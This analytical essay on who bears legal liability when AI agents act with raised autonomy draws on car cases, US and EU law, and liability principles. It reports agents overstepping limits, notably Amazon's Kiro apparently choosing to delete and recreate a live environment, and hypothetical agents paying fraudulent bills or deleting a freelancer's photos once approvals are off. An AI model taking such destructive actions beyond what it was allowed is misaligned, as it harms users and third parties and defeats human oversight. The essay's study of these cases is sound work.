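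Responsibility is easier to trace in a car than in an AI agent. Tesla wrote the software, built the car, chose the defaults and received the records of McGee's strikeouts, so NHTSA and the plaintiffs knew which company to pursue. For the invoice agent, those functions are split among the lab, the software firm and the employer. A law can deal with this by choosing one party, as the UK Act does for each authorised car even though carmakers buy parts and software from many suppliers. The software firm would be the natural choice for the invoice agent as long as it controls the harness, but a poor choice if the employer had edited the harness. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, there may be no company to name.

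The conditions of use are also easier to define for a car. SAE expects level 3 and 4 features to work only within their domain, although drivers could use Autopilot, a level 2 system, outside its domain. The invoice agent could meet SAE's standard because its harness can hold any bill from an unknown supplier, in a foreign currency or without a purchase order. A general coding agent that can run any command has no comparable boundary, and neither did MJ Rathbun, whose operator had given it access to most of the internet. Lessons from cars therefore apply better to agents with narrow jobs.

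Cars can also monitor their drivers. Tesla measures force on the steering wheel and, in newer cars, uses a cabin camera. An approval prompt on a clerk's screen usually has no such check, but this is partly offset because a payment can wait. If the clerk is away from the desk, the 2,300-euro bill stays unpaid, whereas a car at 62 miles per hour keeps moving when its driver looks down. With an agent, inattention is dangerous mainly when the clerk keeps approving prompts without reading them.

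The last difference between cars and agents is who can edit the software, and it is smaller than it seems for agents that a company hosts. Tesla changed the behaviour of two million cars through software, and a company that hosts an agent can likewise change every customer's approval screen. But most Tesla owners can't rewrite Autopilot, while anyone can edit their own copy of OpenClaw. NHTSA also knows how many cars exist, so it can track how many have received a fix. Nobody has a similar count of downloaded agents, so nobody could tell when a recall of one was complete.

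The firm could copy Tesla's strikeouts fairly easily. Its harness could measure how long each bill stays open before the clerk approves it. If the clerk approves, say, twenty bills in under five seconds each, the harness could hold the rest until the next morning. Time on screen is a crude measure, as force on the steering wheel was for Tesla, because a clerk could leave each bill open while reading the news. Planting fake invoices would better test whether the clerk reads the bills. If the firm collects these times and sees that a clerk has approved thousands of bills unread, but changes nothing, it will have about as much knowledge of the clerk's misuse as Tesla had of McGee's.

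## Foreseeable misuse and substantial modification when someone raises the level

Makers have to guard against foreseeable misuse, which means uses they didn't intend but should have expected. A maker that knows how customers misuse its product can be liable for the results, as Tesla was in the Benavides case. But if someone makes a safe product dangerous by changing it after the sale, responsibility can shift to whoever changed it, under a doctrine called substantial modification.

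The doctrines of foreseeable misuse and substantial modification conflict when a customer raises an agent's autonomy level, because the same change can fit both. If the customer turns off approvals, an injured person's lawyer will call that a predictable use of a product that includes a setting for it. The maker's lawyer will call it a change that removed the product's main safety feature.

Consider four changes to the invoice agent:

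- The clerk turns approvals off with a switch that the software firm built into a new version.
- The employer's IT department edits the installed program to remove the firm's 10,000-euro limit, which no setting can lift.
- A consultant replaces the firm's harness with one that has no approval step, but keeps the model.
- A rival firm retrains an open-weight model so that it stops asking about changed bank details, and sells an invoice agent built on it.

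In each case, the agent then pays a fraudulent bill that the clerk would otherwise have seen.

### A hole cut in a safety gate

American product liability law varies by state. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has dealt with removed safety features several times, and the leading case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at a factory run by Plastic Jewel Parts, where he operated a moulding machine made by Reed-Prentice. Reed-Prentice had fitted the machine with a gate that covered the moulds, and the machine wouldn't run with the gate open.

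Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, but the closed gate got in the way, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. Robinson's hand went through the hole while the machine was running, and the moulds closed on it.

The jury put 40% of the responsibility on Reed-Prentice, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It accepted that makers have to plan for some unintended uses. For example, a screwdriver's maker should expect people to pry open cans with it, and should make the shank strong enough for that. But the court held that foreseeability doesn't matter when a customer deliberately defeats a safety feature. The maker's duty is to sell a product that is safe at the time of sale.

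Reed-Prentice foresaw the hole, because its representatives had seen machines with the same hole at the factory shortly before the sale. It had even complained to Plastic Jewel in a letter. Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, pointed out that Reed-Prentice could have spent $200 to add controls that stopped the $28,000 machine unless the operator had both hands on buttons.

The dissent is persuasive on these facts. The majority's rule makes more sense for an ordinary manufacturer, which can't track what buyers do to every machine. That reason is weaker for software that reports its settings back to the company that made it.

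### Removable guards and the duty to warn

The court limited the rule six years later in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. Someone had taken the guard off, and a roll of paper fell from a pallet onto the driver's head. According to the New York Appellate Division's earlier ruling in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, the driver was breaking his employer's rule but following a shipping clerk's instructions. The Court of Appeals let the claim continue because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without its guard, but it didn't decide whether the maker was liable.

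In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard missing, the court held that a maker can be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a safety feature, even if the removal protects it from a claim about the design. The warning claim may be worth little, though. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court, the jury had put only 5% of the responsibility on the maker and 95% on the employer. After a partial retrial, the injured worker was held a third responsible.

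### Which case fits a built-in switch

A built-in switch is closest to the removable guard in *Lopez*. Because the software firm designed the switch to let customers run the agent without approvals, it can't easily argue that the clerk defeated a safety feature by using it. The IT department's edit is closer to *Robinson*. The firm had made the limit impossible to lift through the settings, and the employer found a way around it.

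The forklift comparison would only get an injured person to a trial, where they would still have to show that the agent wasn't reasonably safe with the switch in it. A coding agent's maker could answer that some users run the agent in a sandbox, where approvals add little. The invoice firm has a weaker answer, because a sandbox doesn't recover money that has left the bank.

A warning next to the switch would help the firm only if it told the clerk something useful. New York law doesn't require warnings about obvious dangers. The clerk already knows that turning off approvals means fewer questions, but may not know that the agent will also stop holding bills with changed bank details. A firm may have a stronger duty if it learns that a customer plans to disable a safeguard. In one case, the New York Appellate Division left open whether a manufacturer had given adequate warning once it learned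 that an employer intended to disable its machine's safety devices.

Another New York case suggests an argument about approval fatigue. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a farmer had removed a plastic shield from a post-hole digger because the shield had broken in use and he expected a replacement to break too. The digger later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. The defendants relied on the substantial modification defence, but the court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that the removal of a safety feature doesn't automatically free the maker from liability if the feature itself was badly designed.

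Approval prompts can also stop working through ordinary use. If the firm sends the clerk 200 nearly identical prompts in an afternoon and the clerk then turns them off, a lawyer could argue that the firm designed a safety feature that was bound to fail. The argument is untested, but the firm's records of unread approvals would support it.

It is unclear whether any of these cases would apply to the invoice agent. They all involved machines that injured people, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an employer that pays a fraudster would probably have to rely on its contract or on negligence. New York courts assess a design as of the time the product leaves the maker's hands, and an agent that the firm hosts on its own servers never fully leaves them.

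### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee. Unlike most product liability law, the bill covers financial harm, so the employer's lost payment would count.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that meets two conditions:

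1. The developer neither authorised the change nor reasonably anticipated it when the product left its control.
2. The change alters the product's purpose, use, function, design or intended manner of use.

A change that only reduces risk doesn't count as a substantial modification. A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes liable as if it were the developer, and the original developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by that modification.

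Under the bill's first condition, Reed-Prentice couldn't have used its defence, because the company anticipated the hole in the safety gate and the hole therefore wouldn't have been a substantial modification. The bill lets foreseeability limit the modification defence, which the court in *Robinson* refused to do.

A deployer can also become liable by intentionally misusing a product contrary to its intended use. Suppose the software firm's manual says the agent is "intended only for use with approvals on", but the firm still ships the switch that turns them off. An employer that told its clerks to use the switch might be liable for misuse. The firm might also be liable, because the bill makes developers liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous when misused in foreseeable ways. If both contributed to the loss, each could owe compensation for its own part.

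### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this date from 9 December.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even if they were careful. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

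Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals, which explain the EU's rules, extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances" and give lack of concentration as an example. A clerk who approves the 201st invoice without reading it fits that description well. The recitals also say that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a warning next to the off switch would protect the firm less than it would in New York.

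However, the directive covers few of the losses an invoice agent is likely to cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial loss isn't covered. An employer whose agent pays a fraudster has no claim under the directive, and neither does a freelancer whose own payment went to the wrong account.

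The directive could apply if the agent destroyed personal files. Suppose a freelance designer shares a folder with the employer so the agent can collect her invoices, and she also keeps family photos there. The agent normally asks the clerk before deleting files. After the clerk turns approvals off, the agent deletes everything in the folder. If the designer has no backup, she could claim the cost of recovering the photos.

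### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Whom the designer can sue depends partly on who modified the agent. If product safety law already defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee the change.
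2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer.

Turning off approvals increases the risk, so it easily meets the second condition. The first condition depends on the software firm's own risk assessment. If the assessment covers customers who run the agent without approvals, the clerk's change isn't substantial. Leaving the switch out of the assessment to avoid this result probably wouldn't help the firm much, because a court judging whether the agent was defective would still ask what use was reasonably foreseeable, and the firm would struggle to argue that it didn't expect anyone to use a switch it had built.

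The meaning of "outside the manufacturer's control" is less clear. The directive defines control to include modifications that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to, as well as the manufacturer's ability to supply software updates. It does not make clear whether that ability is enough by itself. If it is, almost all modern software stays within its manufacturer's control, and a customer who modifies it could hardly ever become a manufacturer. Courts may well choose a narrower reading, because under the broad one the modification rule would rarely apply to software.

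Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one, or by not prohibiting it. So a firm that lets outside tools connect to its agent hasn't thereby consented to all of them. A labelled switch in the firm's own settings looks much more like consent.

The firm clearly controls its own updates, so if it ships one that raises the default threshold from 500 to 5,000 euros, it can't defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe when the customer bought it. A large enough update might bring an older agent under the new directive, since the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification.

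The employer's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the firm owes the designer either. If a defect in the agent and someone else's conduct together caused the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was also at fault.

### The open-source exemption

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a harness on GitHub aren't liable under it if someone's copy deletes files. If the software firm builds that harness into a product it sells, the firm, not the volunteers, is responsible for defects in the harness.

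The exemption depends on both the software's licence and how the supplier provides it. Open-source software can fall under the directive if the supplier charges for it, or if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

Open-weight models are a harder case because the directive's wording leaves two questions open. If a company releases a model for free but charges for a hosted version, a court could see the free release as part of that business. Many open-weight models also come without training data or code, so they may not count as open-source software.

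### Intended purpose and Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies but doesn't itself compensate anyone. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

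High-risk purposes include uses in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Paying suppliers isn't among the purposes the Act lists, so the invoice agent probably isn't high-risk at level 2 or level 5. Turning off approvals doesn't change its purpose. If the employer used the agent to score the clerks' performance, it could become high-risk even if a person had to approve every step.

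Article 25 lists three ways in which a deployer or another company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

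Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. The requirements include effective human oversight, so removing an approval step could be a substantial modification if the system's compliance depended on that step.

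Suppose a version of the agent also decides how much credit to give individual customers, and its provider relied on a clerk's approval to meet the oversight requirement. An employer that edits the software to remove the approval would probably become the provider. That would be much less likely if the original provider had tested the agent without approvals and planned for employers to use it that way.

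This part of the Act doesn't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Most of the Act's other rules began to apply on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as influential but not strictly binding. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company probably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a credit decision among several agents.

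The draft covers classification, so it leaves open whether raising an agent's autonomy is a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain were still in development in June.

### The one-third rule for retrained models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that agents run on. Someone who retrains a model may become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

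A rough calculation shows how high that threshold is. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose the original developer trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 9 × 10²³. If the rival firm retrains the whole model on 100 million tokens of examples in which the agent pays without asking, it uses:

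6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm could stop the model from asking altogether without coming close to counting as its provider. Computing power may be a reasonable measure of how much more capable a model has become, but it is a poor measure of how much its autonomy has changed.

### The four changes under each set of rules

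The table gives the most likely results. For the two product liability columns, it assumes the harm is of a kind the law covers. For the AI Act, it assumes the agent is high-risk, since Article 25 otherwise wouldn't apply.

| Change | New York cases | AI LEAD Act, if passed | EU product liability | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk uses the built-in switch | The firm may be liable, as in *Lopez* | The firm may be liable; the employer may be too, if this was intentional misuse | The firm remains the manufacturer | The firm remains the provider if its assessment covered the switch |
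| The employer edits out the limit | The firm probably isn't liable for the design, as in *Robinson*, but may have had to warn | The employer is liable as a developer, unless the firm should have anticipated the edit | The employer may become a manufacturer | The employer probably becomes the provider |
| The consultant replaces the harness | The consultant is responsible for the new harness | The consultant is a developer | The consultant is probably a manufacturer | The consultant probably becomes the provider |
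| The rival firm retrains the model | The rival firm is responsible for its agent | The rival firm is a developer | The rival firm is a manufacturer | The rival firm is the provider of the agent, but not of the model |

When a clerk uses a built-in switch to turn off approvals, the firm that built the switch keeps most of the responsibility because it planned for the change. The clerk's employer also has duties under the AI Act, which requires a company that deploys a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. If the instructions require approvals for credit decisions, an employer that lets clerks turn them off could break these rules without becoming the provider. The firm would then have to explain why it shipped a switch that its own instructions forbid customers to use.

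Under the EU directive, someone who modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service. The employer that edited the agent doesn't supply it to anyone. "Putting into service" means the first use, in the course of business, of a product that wasn't on the market before, and the firm had already sold this agent. But the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, so the employer's first use of the edited agent might count as putting it into service. Courts will have to decide which reading is right.

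Even if the employer became a manufacturer, it might not have to pay for the designer's photos. A modifier isn't liable if it proves that the defect involved a part of the product that its modification didn't affect, and the IT department changed the payment limit but not file deletion.

The harness was most of what the software firm sold, so by writing their own, the consultant has arguably built a new product instead of modifying the old one. Either way, the consultant is responsible for the missing approval step. The AI LEAD Act would count the consultant as a developer because they designed or coded the system.

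The lab that trained the model has a good defence in the EU, because the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the product someone else built around it. The lab would lose that defence if the model itself were defective, for example if it deleted files after the clerk had told it not to.

The rival firm that retrained the model sells the agent under its own name, so it is the manufacturer under the directive and the provider under the AI Act, regardless of how the one-third rule applies to the model. The AI LEAD Act expressly includes fine-tuning in its definition of design, so the firm would also be responsible for how it retrained the model.

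The original model developer's position is less certain. Under the AI LEAD Act, it could argue that the rival firm had modified its model. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to retrain clearly anticipates retraining, and a court would have to decide whether the developer should also have anticipated that someone would train the model to stop asking for approval.

In the EU, the developer could argue that the defect didn't exist when it released the model. A manufacturer can lose that defence for software it still controls, but the developer can't update or recall a copy on the rival firm's disks. Publishing a model's weights may therefore reduce both the developer's power to prevent later changes and its liability for them.

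## Who pays when an agent with too much autonomy causes harm

Product liability law leaves many losses with whoever suffers them. Suppose the clerk turns approvals off and the invoice agent then pays 23,000 euros to a fraudster posing as a regular supplier. The employer bears that loss unless some law or contract shifts it to the software firm or the lab. The EU's product liability directive doesn't cover it, because the loss is purely financial. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such a law.

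American law has gaps too. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent does something that would be a crime for a person.

Lawmakers could fill these gaps by placing liability on whoever controls the agent, whoever benefits from its work, or whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

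### What agency law offers

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an estate agent selling a house. The person they act for, the principal, is generally responsible for what the agent does within the authority the principal has given. If the law treated the invoice agent as the employer's agent, the employer would be responsible for Thursday's payment, because turning approvals off had widened the invoice agent's authority.

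In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this body of law to AI only as an "analytic lens". Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. But AI agents raise similar problems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises three that Kolt identified: the principal may not know what the agent knows, the limits of the agent's authority may be unclear, and the agent may not act in the principal's interest. The first could arise if the invoice agent had the supplier's new account number in its history but the clerk had never seen it.

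Kolt also suggests treating agency as a continuum, so that the case for applying agency law gets stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. If courts did this and kept the usual rule that principals pay, employers would be liable for more harm as their agents became more autonomous. Kolt doesn't seem to want that result. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Kolt favours holding an agent's makers liable, along the lines of product liability. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also argues against applying agency law directly and uses it instead as a list of harms to avoid. Agency law is probably more useful for identifying what can go wrong with an agent than for deciding who pays.

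### Liability that follows control

The best argument for tying liability to control is that people should pay for harm they could have prevented. Negligence law already works roughly this way, since it holds people liable for foreseeable harm that they didn't take reasonable care to avoid.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, proposed an "autonomy scale" to help courts and lawmakers apply this idea to agents. It used the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as its model because the Act moves responsibility for driving from the driver to a company when a car drives itself.

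Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief based on that work, sets out five levels based on how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Most of the liability stays with the user at levels 1 and 2 but moves to the developers at level 5. The brief is less consistent about level 3, where its summary says that responsibility begins to shift but its main text still treats the user as in charge.

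Interface uses "developer" for anyone who builds the model or harness, or otherwise shapes what the agent can do. It would often hold these developers jointly responsible, so an injured person doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. An insurer could pay the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Strict liability, which applies even to someone who took reasonable care, might be appropriate at level 5 but not at levels 1 to 3.

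Greater liability for level 5 agents could also change what developers build. A software firm might prefer to sell an agent that asks for approval before making financial transactions.

One objection is that a single autonomy level is too coarse to determine who controlled a particular action. With the 500-euro approval threshold on, the invoice agent pays a 480-euro bill that nobody has seen and a 2,300-euro bill that the clerk has approved. The agent's level is the same in both cases, but the employer had much more control over the second payment. A court would do better to consider how much control the employer had over the payment in dispute than to rely on the agent's level.

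Joint responsibility also groups the lab with the software firm, although the lab can't see or change the firm's approval rules. This is convenient for an injured person, but the lab and the firm would still have to split the cost, and the scale doesn't specify how.

### When the user chose the high level

If the scale were applied mechanically, the employer could reduce its liability by turning approvals off. When the clerk approves the fraudulent 23,000-euro bill, the employer bears the loss because it was in charge. But if the clerk has turned approvals off, nobody at the employer sees the bill, and the software firm bears the loss.

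Interface warns that users who think they are "off the hook" might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents, and it wants users to keep a duty to choose and oversee agents carefully. It acknowledges that the UK comparison is weaker here, because nobody authorises agents the way the UK government authorises self-driving cars. Users therefore can't rely on an official judgement that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

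This repair works, but it changes what "control" means. The employer had no control over the payment on Thursday, but on Monday it had full control over whether anyone would see payments like it. When people can change an agent's autonomy level, liability should depend mainly on who controlled that level, and less on who was watching when the harm occurred.

Who should pay can differ between agents that run at the same level, depending on who chose it. An employer that knowingly turned off approvals should bear much of the loss. If the developer raised the default in an update and the employer never noticed, the developer should bear more of it. If the product has no lower setting, as with Comet, the user chose only whether to use it, and the developer chose the level. MJ Rathbun's operator chose the level and would be the obvious person to pay if they could be found.

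The choice also has to be real. If a clerk turned approvals off only because the firm's prompts numbered in the hundreds and left out the bank details, the clerk's employer has a reasonable complaint against the firm.

### Liability that follows benefit

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer generally pays for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. One justification is that the employer profits from the work and should therefore bear its risks. If the employer replaces two clerks with an agent, it keeps the saved wages, so it seems unfair for an outsider to pay for the agent's mistakes.

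Lior uses *respondeat superior* to argue for strict liability for harm caused by AI agents, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. Lior accepts that an agent may have several principals, including its developer and its deployer, and that they may be jointly liable. An injured person wouldn't have to prove that any of them was careless, which helps when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did.

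The trouble is that everyone in the chain benefits. Suppose the invoice agent saves the employer 2,000 euros a month in staff time. The employer pays the software firm 300 euros of that, and the firm passes 60 euros to the lab. Ignoring other costs, the monthly gains are 1,700, 240 and 60 euros. If they shared the 23,000-euro loss in the same proportions, they would pay:

| Party | Share of the benefit | Share of the loss |
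| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer | 85% | 19,550 euros |
| Software firm | 12% | 2,760 euros |
| Lab | 3% | 690 euros |

These shares would be the same whether the employer had turned approvals off, the firm had shipped a faulty update or the lab's model had ignored an instruction. A firm that pays only 12% of the damage from its own mistakes has little reason to fix them. Benefit is a better reason for ensuring that victims get paid than for deciding who should bear the cost in the end. Lior's proposal also doesn't rely on benefit alone, since it would place a major burden on manufacturers, and on hackers after a security breach.

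### Liability for whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take the precaution. Interface relies partly on the same idea when it assigns responsibility to those "best positioned to prevent harm".

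Suppose one employer in fifty loses 23,000 euros a year to fraudsters who change a supplier's bank details, an average of 460 euros per employer. The software firm could add a rule that holds every payment to a changed account. If the rule costs 20,000 euros and the firm has a thousand customers, that is 20 euros per customer, while an employer that built the same check for itself might pay 3,000 euros. The lab could train its model to ask more often, but couldn't make sure that a clerk was there to answer. The firm can therefore prevent the fraud most cheaply, and should pay for the loss if it doesn't.

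Once the firm has shipped the rule, leaving it on is the cheapest precaution, so an employer that turns it off should bear the loss. This principle also covers a user who chose a high autonomy level, a case for which the autonomy scale needs a special exception.

The main objection is that courts rarely know these costs. They assess them after the harm, when the missing precaution seems obvious and its cost is in dispute. Several parties may also have been able to prevent the same harm at the same cost, as with the agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan. And who pays may change with every new feature, which makes it hard for a firm to buy insurance or set a price.

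Even so, this principle seems the best of the three for agents whose users can change the autonomy level. It takes account of what each party knew and could do, and it gives the firm a reason to build good approval rules and the employer a reason to keep them.

### How contracts move the loss

Whatever principle the law adopts, the firm and the employer can change much of the result by contract. The firm's terms could make the employer responsible for everything the agent does under its account and for every approval its staff give. They could also cap what the firm owes at one year's fees. If the employer pays 300 euros a month, it would then recover at most 3,600 of its 23,000 euros from the firm, even if the firm's update had caused the payment. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such caps after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but the caps usually apply to ordinary mistakes.

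A clause about approvals favours the firm more than it may seem to, because a clerk's 201st click of the afternoon counts the same as a careful decision. This is so even though the firm designed the approval prompt and may have records showing that nobody read it.

An employer with enough bargaining power could negotiate better terms, but many don't have it. Interface says that companies further down the chain often unjustly carry the legal burden because they are weaker in contract negotiations. A law that shifts liability to developers could therefore change little between businesses if developers use their contracts to shift it back.

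Contracts have much less effect on outsiders' claims. If the freelance designer whose photos the agent deleted has to spend 2,000 euros to recover them, the firm's terms don't limit her claim, because she never agreed to them. The EU directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured person.

The firm can still protect itself with an indemnity, a promise by the employer to repay it for claims like the designer's. She would collect 2,000 euros from the firm, which would collect the same amount from the employer. If the employer had gone bankrupt, the firm would bear the loss, but the designer would still have her money. Her position would be weaker if her own contract with the employer limited what she could claim from it.

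### California bars one defence

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes it as "narrow but targeted".

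If someone sued over the invoice agent in California, neither the firm nor the employer could defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted by itself. A high autonomy level would not excuse the people who built the agent or those who turned approvals off.

Defendants keep their other arguments and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies, as PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* explains. The firm could still argue that the employer turned approvals off, and the employer could argue that the firm's warning was useless. AB 316 leaves the court to divide the loss between them. It also creates no new right to sue, so an injured person still has to show that somebody broke a duty, and much of the gap Weil described remains.

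### Federal proposals

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would keep AI safe better than making its creators "liable for what they build", as Stanciuc reports. But several members of Congress think existing law doesn't make the creators' liability clear enough.

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of their proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and described it as a minimum standard that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).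 Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

The designer is a third party, so a rule like this could help her, but the employer is a customer and would probably have to rely on its contract. Because the bill is aimed at frontier AI companies, the lab would pay. This makes sense if the model deleted files after being told not to, but less sense if it behaved as usual and the employer had removed the approval step, because the lab had no say in that. Labs would probably respond by demanding indemnities from the firms that build on their models.

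Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy covers hacking and would apply to the operators of agents as well as the developers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

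Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would confirm that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers who use AI remain responsible for checking its output, and would require developers to publish their models' specifications, PYMNTS reports. Placing more responsibility on the user than on the developer is reasonable when a tool drafts advice for a professional to read, but it would be a poor fit for an agent that acts before anyone has checked its output.

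### The Kiro outage

A 13-hour interruption to part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in mid-December 2025 shows how hard it can be to agree on what went wrong. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. According to The Decoder's summary, the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

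Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI as the story claims". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Gizmodo reports that Amazon also told the newspaper this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

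Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about whether a second incident had affected AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than they look. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that in this case Kiro had its operator's permissions, and that a human error had given it more access than expected. So a setting made the deletion possible, and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete.

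Amazon is right that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. But excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent than with an ordinary tool, because an agent can delete an environment without being told to.

Amazon's distinction between access and autonomy is also weak. If an autonomy level is a property of the whole running system, it includes the system's permissions. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts another person between an agent and the systems it could damage. Amazon therefore responded to what it called an access problem partly by limiting what its agents can do alone.

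### Allocating the loss

Amazon built and ran Kiro, set its permissions and employed the engineers, so it would bear the loss from the December outage under every principle. It had also encouraged its staff to use Kiro over competing tools, according to Gizmodo. The principles lead to different results only if different companies hold these roles. Suppose a retailer had bought Kiro, one of its administrators had made the same permissions mistake, and the outage had cost the retailer 100,000 euros.

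| Principle | What matters most | Who would bear most of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control over each action | Nobody at the retailer approved the deletion | Amazon |
| Control over the level | The retailer's administrator granted the access | The retailer |
| Benefit | The retailer gets the engineering work, and Amazon gets a fee | The retailer |
| Cheapest prevention | The retailer could have narrowed one role; Amazon could have made Kiro ask before deleting any live environment | Depends on what each knew |

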